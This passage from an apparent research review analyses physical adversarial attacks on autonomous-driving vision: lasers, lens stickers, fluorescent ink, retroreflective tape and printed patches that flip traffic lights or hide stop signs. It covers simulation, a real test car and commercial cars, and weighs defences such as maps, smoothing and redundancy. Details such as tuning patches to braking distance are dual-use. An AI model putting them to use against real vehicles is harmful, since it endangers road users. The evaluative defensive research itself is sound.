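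Changing how the camera reads its sensor would be a more direct defence. Starting each frame at a random row would move the stripe from frame to frame, and reading the rows in random order would break it up across the image. These changes would make the laser much less useful but would not protect against a printed patch, so a car would also need a defence against patches.

An attacker can also put a sticker on the camera lens. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier attacks that used small stickers, a translucent pattern or a coloured film. Unlike a poster, a sticker on the lens affects every image the camera takes. It is too close to be in focus, so it probably appears as a faint blur, which defences that look for high entropy or abrupt changes between pixels may miss. However, the attacker needs access to the camera, which Yuan and colleagues consider unrealistic.

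### Light on the object

Other attacks use light to change how an object looks. Fluorescent ink is transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow, so a traffic sign marked with it can look normal to most drivers and cameras. Yuan and colleagues tested the ink on eight sign classifiers with five defences, including adversarial training and random changes to the input. The attack succeeded at least 96.7% of the time with each defence.

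None of the five was designed for patches, so their failure isn't evidence about patch defences. Several of the defended models were also poor classifiers even without an attack. After adversarial training, only one was more than 40% accurate, at 51%. A model that still recognises ordinary signs well after such training would better test whether it can help.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a car could check signs against a detailed map, since signs rarely change. They point out that traffic lights are different. A map can store a light's location but can't confirm that a light that appears green is green.

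Retroreflective tape sends light back towards its source, so an attack that uses it needs no lamp other than the car's headlights. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, in *WIP* (2024), put tape of the same colour as the background on a stop sign. The tape is hard to notice by day but shines in headlights at night. In this preliminary study, a small YOLO detector missed the sign in 18 of 20 photographs taken from 5 m away.

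The same study shows why such tests need a control. From 7 m away, the detector missed the sign in 50% of the photographs with the tape and 45% of those without it. With 20 photographs per setting, that is a difference of one photograph. At 5 m, the detector missed only 15% without the tape, so the effect there was real. Tsuruoka and colleagues left defences for future work.

Cao and colleagues provide the most direct test of transfer between light attacks. They trained traffic-sign recognition models on one type of attack at a time (infrared spots, laser lines, shadows or projected graffiti), then tested each model on all four. Average accuracy was noticeably lower than with SafeSign, their method for repairing the image before recognition. Models trained on all four types at once were still 13.8% behind SafeSign on average. The researchers think the variety of disturbances makes signs of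 the same class look less alike, which blurs the differences between classes.

SafeSign learned to repair artificial disturbances, which a neural network generated and confined to different parts of the sign, without training on any of these four attacks. Its accuracy varied by less than 1.5% between the four real attack types. Training on a broad range of artificial changes transferred better here than training on examples of the attacks themselves. PBCAT similarly gained from adding noise that no real attacker would use. However, the four light attacks followed published designs, and a pattern optimised against SafeSign could be much harder to repair.

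## Printed patches on real roads and in complete driving systems

Almost every score so far comes from patches that researchers added to image files. Two of the papers on training defences treat such digital tests as a reliable guide to printed attacks. Metzen and colleagues call the digital patch a "strictly stronger" threat than a printed one. Li and colleagues consider digital tests sufficient because printing errors and changes in lighting usually make attacks less successful in the physical world.

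### When a digital test covers a printed patch

This argument is valid under certain conditions. Suppose the attacker designs a pattern $\xi$, and after printing, lighting and the camera have altered it, the detector receives $g(\xi)$. If every such $g(\xi)$ belongs to $\mathcal{S}$, the set of patterns allowed in the digital test, then

$$\max_{\xi \in \mathcal{S}} L(g(\xi)) \;\le\; \max_{\xi \in \mathcal{S}} L(\xi)$$

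where $L$ is the detector's average loss over the test images and patch positions. A digital attacker could have used $g(\xi)$ directly, so printing can't make the worst case any worse.

Researchers can only estimate the right-hand side, though, so a printed patch that their search missed could do more damage than they estimate. The inequality also applies only when $L$ is the same on both sides, which means the same detector, kind of scene and spread of positions. A poster under a real traffic light differs in most of these respects from the test that Metzen and colleagues used for MAT.

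| | Digital test of MAT | Poster under a real light |
|---|---|---|
| Size in the image | 64 × 64 pixels throughout | Grows as the car approaches |
| Position | Random, never over a light | Directly below the light |
| Number | One per image | One for each light attacked |
| Surface | Flat and facing the camera | Seen at an angle, with shadows or glare |
| Scenes | One pattern for a whole dataset | One pattern for a single junction |

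In the Bosch images, an 80 cm poster below an average light would be about 29 pixels wide, assuming the light is 30 cm wide. The poster would reach 64 pixels when the car had covered a little over half the distance to the light, and from then on it would be larger than any patch in the test. Strictly speaking, the test doesn't cover the poster at smaller sizes either, because a fixed 64-pixel pattern would have to include the scenery around the poster, which differs from image to image.

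Position probably matters more than size, because an average over random positions says little about the one spot directly below a light.

Li and colleagues' version of the argument has fewer gaps, because they attack clothes digitally and draw conclusions about similar clothes in the physical world. But a weaker physical attack may not lead to a better result, because the defence can also perform worse on real images. In Zheng and colleagues' printed test, for example, PAD lost the lead it had in the digital test because it erased people by mistake.

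### From road images to an automated car

After their digital experiments, Pavlitska and colleagues ran two trials with printed posters under traffic lights. None of their detectors had a defence against patches, so the trials showed how well digital attacks carry over to the road but did not test whether digital defences do.

In the digital stage, the patches made the detectors classify red lights as green in images from all four datasets. YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. The researchers attribute this to better augmentation and stronger regularisation in YOLOv8's training, neither of which targets adversarial patches.

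For the first printed trial, they used a mobile traffic light of the kind found at construction sites. They labelled 388 photographs of it in different outdoor places, half showing red and half green, and compared several detectors on these images without a patch. They chose a YOLOv7 model trained on the Bosch dataset. Its nearly perfect mAP of 0.996 should make it easier to tell the patch's effect from the detector's own errors.

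But the mobile light looked larger in these photographs than the lights in the training data. The photographs were taken from 2 to 10 m away, and the detector found the light reliably only from more than 6 m. At 4 m, it might therefore have missed the light even without the poster.

The printed posters were 45, 60 and 75 cm wide. The smallest failed to hide the red light at longer distances, while the other two worked about equally well at every distance. One patch relabelled the light as green in the digital test, but its printed version only hid the red light. Printing changed the type of failure as well as weakening the attack, and recall for red lights alone wouldn't reveal this change.

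The second trial took place in a closed test area in Karlsruhe with about 2 km of road. The researchers' car, based on an Audi Q5, drove itself using the ATLAS framework and a YOLOv8 detector trained on the DriveU dataset. The posters were 40, 60 or 80 cm wide, and the largest worked best. The table summarises the results.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Several relevant lights, poster under one of them | The unaffected light decided, and the car did the right thing |
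| One light, bright clear sky | Slightly lower confidence, no flip |
| One light, overcast sky | Flips from red to green, but not consistently |
| Medium distance | The system reported green, and the car drove on without slowing down |
| Less than 7 m | The system sometimes recovered and switched rapidly between red and green, so the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking hard |
| Less than 2 m | The system always recovered the red light, but the car stopped beyond the line, in the junction |

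Brighter weather weakened the patches, as brighter light did in Zheng and colleagues' photographs. A road test on a sunny day could therefore make a detector look safer than it is.

The paper's description of the set-up places the car between 1 and 7 m from the light, but its results describe flips at "medium distances" and recovery below 7 m, which implies that the flips happened farther away. The paper also calls the flips reliable at medium distances but inconsistent under an overcast sky. The safest conclusion is that the poster made the car drive towards a red light on some runs, probably from more than 7 m away.

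A simple calculation shows why recovery at close range can be too late. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With hard braking at 6 m/s² and no reaction time, 7 m is enough only up to 33 km/h, and 2 m only up to 18 km/h. At ordinary town speeds, recognising the red light 2 m away doesn't prevent the car from entering the junction.

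The trial shows that a wrong label can pass through a complete driving system and change what the car does. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because Pavlitska and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor a success rate. They also give no results for a plain poster of the same size. The attack relied on white-box access, which a real attacker might not have.

### Maps, extra lights and extra cameras

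ATLAS handled the three types of attack very differently. It filtered out lights that did not exist. When the detector missed a real light, the system reported the light's state as unknown, and the planner can respond to that by slowing down.

However, the map doesn't help against a wrong colour. ATLAS also accepts detections slightly off the light's stored location, so a false green light right beside the real one may get through. A stricter tolerance would exclude more false lights but would also discard real ones whenever the map or the car's estimated position was slightly wrong.

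When a single poster fools the detector on one traffic light, the car can still use a second light. How much this helps depends on what the software does when the two lights seem to disagree. If it always obeys the red one, an attacker has to fool the detector on every visible light to make the car run a red, but on only one to make it stop at a green. In the Karlsruhe trial, the car followed the unaffected light, but the attack was meant to make a red light look green, so the result doesn't show whether the car would resist the opposite attack as well.

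Extra cameras add less protection than extra traffic lights, because every camera sees the same poster. One of ATLAS's two streams comes from a camera with a medium field of view, and the other alternates between a wide and a telephoto camera. Suppose the poster causes a flip in each stream 30% of the time. Both streams are then wrong 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if the errors always occur together.

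The true figure is probably in between. The poster appears at a different pixel size on each camera, which makes the errors less alike. But the YOLO models for the two streams are likely to share weaknesses if they were trained on the same data. A tester can measure how often both streams are wrong at the same moment and report it alongside each stream's error rate.

### Errors that come in groups

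The same problem arises with smoothing over time. Suppose the software reports green only if the detector reported green in at least six of the last ten frames, and a poster flips red to green in 30% of frames. If each frame fails independently, the probability of at least six flips is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{\,10-k} \approx 0.047$$

or about 5%. If the poster instead makes all ten frames fail together or none of them, the probability is 30%. The flip rate per frame is the same in both cases, but the car gets the colour wrong about six times as often in the second.

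The second case is closer to a poster's likely effect, because the lighting and angle hardly change over ten frames, which last two thirds of a second at 15 frames per second.

If a patch works in most frames, smoothing can help the attacker. When each frame has an independent 70% chance of being flipped, at least six of ten frames are wrong 85% of the time. A defence that lowers the flip rate from 70% to 30% would then reduce the car's errors from 85% to 5%. If all the frames fail together, the same defence reduces them only from 70% to 30%. The benefit of a more robust detector therefore depends on how its remaining errors are correlated across frames, which a test on single images can't measure.

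A hidden Markov model, like the one on the University of Toronto's car, is more sophisticated than a vote, but a few wrong frames in a row can still mislead it. Suppose the model gives the detector a 90% chance of reporting the right colour in each frame and treats its errors as independent. Each "green" multiplies the odds in favour of green by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Even if the model starts with a 99% probability that the light is red, three "green" frames change the odds from 1:99 to 729:99, which makes green 88% likely. At 15 frames per second, that takes a fifth of a second. This calculation ignores the chance that the light really changes in that time. Building the normal order of the colours into the model doesn't help much, because a red light does eventually turn green.

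In the Karlsruhe trial, ATLAS combined detections over time, and its output still switched rapidly between red and green at close range. Stronger smoothing would make a poster take longer to change the output, but it would also delay the car's response to a real change from green to red.

### Whether the car can still stop

Stop signs are simpler to study than traffic lights because they don't change. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector also make a car run it. They printed signs with three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them from 4 to 45 m away. From the videos, they measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

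They then used these rates in a driving simulator. At each frame, the simulator deleted the detected sign with the probability measured for that distance. The rest of the car's software ran normally, with a tracker that kept objects in memory for a short time, a planner from Apollo, and controllers for speed and steering. For each combination of attack and detector, the car made ten runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

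The car never ran the stop sign, although the attacks hid it in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over the distance ranges. The attacks worked best from far away, where a missed detection hardly matters. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop, and between 15 and 20 m YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames under the SIB attack.

The 71% comes from the RP2 attack on YOLOv2, which never detected an ordinary sign beyond 20 m. As a control, averaging YOLOv2's misses on the ordinary sign in the same way gives 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. The attack had its real effect at less than 10 m, where YOLOv2 had detected every ordinary sign.

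Wang and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the distances at which the car had to decide whether to brake. The table compares the original and adapted versions of RP2 on YOLOv2 and of FTE on the other two detectors, at the highest speed reported for each. The missed-frame figures are averages over all nine distance ranges.

| Detector and speed | Missed frames, original | Missed frames, adapted | Stop signs run, original | Stop signs run, adapted |
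|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 71% | 88% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 53% | 70% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 41% | 62% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The share of missed frames rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but the car went from obeying every sign to running every one. The adapted attacks were less effective at lower speeds. With YOLOv5, the car ran the sign in eight of ten runs at 30 mph, but in only one at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment to the patch. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so it gets more chances to recognise the sign in time.

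How hard the car brakes matters for the same reason. At 35 mph, it needs about 20 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s², but 36 m at 3.4 m/s². The original FTE attack hid the sign from YOLOv5 in few frames at 20 m but in all of them at 36 m. With gentle braking, the attack made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with one tracker setting and 50% with another. With hard braking, the car stopped every time with both settings. A finding that an attack has no effect on the complete system therefore applies only to the speed, tracker and braking rate tested.

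The result for stop signs doesn't apply to every object either. When Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian wearing an adversarial pattern on a T-shirt, the original version of the attack already caused a collision in about 47% of runs, and the adapted version raised this to about 82%.

The simulation probably makes attacks look weaker than they are, because it deleted the sign independently in each frame, while a real pattern tends to cause misses in groups. One of the trackers tested drops an object only after 40 missed frames in a row. If each frame has an independent 90% chance of a miss, the chance of missing 40 given frames in a row is only 1.5%. With the same average miss rate but longer runs of misses, the tracker would lose the sign much more often. Replaying the recorded detections in their original order would be a better test.

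The results of the simulation and the Karlsruhe trial seem to conflict, since the original attacks didn't affect the simulated car, while a poster made the real one drive towards a red light. Braking distance helps explain the difference. In both studies, the patches worked better from farther away, and the correct detection often returned as the car approached. The simulated car recognised the sign while it could still stop, but the real car sometimes recognised the red light too late. The attacks also had different goals. Briefly failing to detect a stop sign may not matter if the tracker retains the sign, whereas a false green light signals the car to continue.

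### Tests of commercial cars

Commercial cars are also harder to attack because their detectors' weights are secret. Wang and colleagues studied traffic-sign recognition in four recent car models from leading US brands, testing them on the roof of an empty parking structure. They optimised stickers for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then drove each car past the printed signs at 5 mph. Not every car recognised both types of sign, which left five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two source models, this gave 30 tests of three runs each.

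An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it. The attacks failed on every run in 28 of the 30 tests and succeeded on every run in the other two. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to other academic models. No map would have listed signs on a parking roof, so stored sign locations can't explain why the attacks failed.

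Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One came from RP2, which had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. FTE had the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its developers had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this study. A low average transfer rate on academic models therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular product is safe. This also limits what digital tests can show about physical ones, since a digital score applies only to the model tested.

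Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the low success rate. To measure it, they placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because no attack fooled the one car that didn't keep signs in memory, and the car that two attacks fooled had kept the stop sign in memory in every trial of the memory test.

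The low driving speed may also have helped the cars. In Wang and colleagues' own model, a car that needs time $t$ to store a sign has about

$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

chances to do so over a distance $d$ at speed $v$. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them. Covering 50 m takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had about six times as many chances in the test as they would have at 30 mph. Some attacks that failed on the roof might succeed in normal traffic.

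The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of the brands they may have tested, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. Other models of the same brand may use different cameras or software.

They also applied the model to white-box attacks on academic detectors, using printed signs at distances of up to 30 m. RP2 hid the sign in 57% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. It worked in every frame beyond 25 m but in 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, where the car could still detect and store the sign. SIB had no such weak range, and its estimated success rate was 45%. The model multiplies the success rates for different parts of the approach as if they were independent, so these estimates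 are probably too low if an attack that works in one part tends to work in the next.

The results for SIB also depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Against models it wasn't optimised on, the attack had an estimated success rate of 12% for hiding a real sign and 64% for creating a fake one. The memory for signs makes hiding harder than creating a fake, although hiding looked easier when measured by single frames. Hiding is therefore also easier to defend against.

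Physical measurements can differ a lot even when the attack is nominally the same. Both studies of stop signs reproduced FTE against YOLOv5 and tested it outdoors on printed signs. Within 30 m, the detector missed the sign in about 12% of frames in the 2023 study and 48% in the later one. Differences in the reproduced patterns, cameras or surroundings could all have contributed. Testing a single printed pattern at one place on one day gives only a rough idea of how robust a detector is.

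Neither study tested attacks that change a sign's class. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of such attacks would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. For a traffic light, later readings have to replace earlier ones because the colour can change at any time. The readings just before the car reaches its braking distance matter most. A test of red-to-green attacks should therefore report results for that part of the approach separately, at several speeds, and record whether the car stopped before the line.
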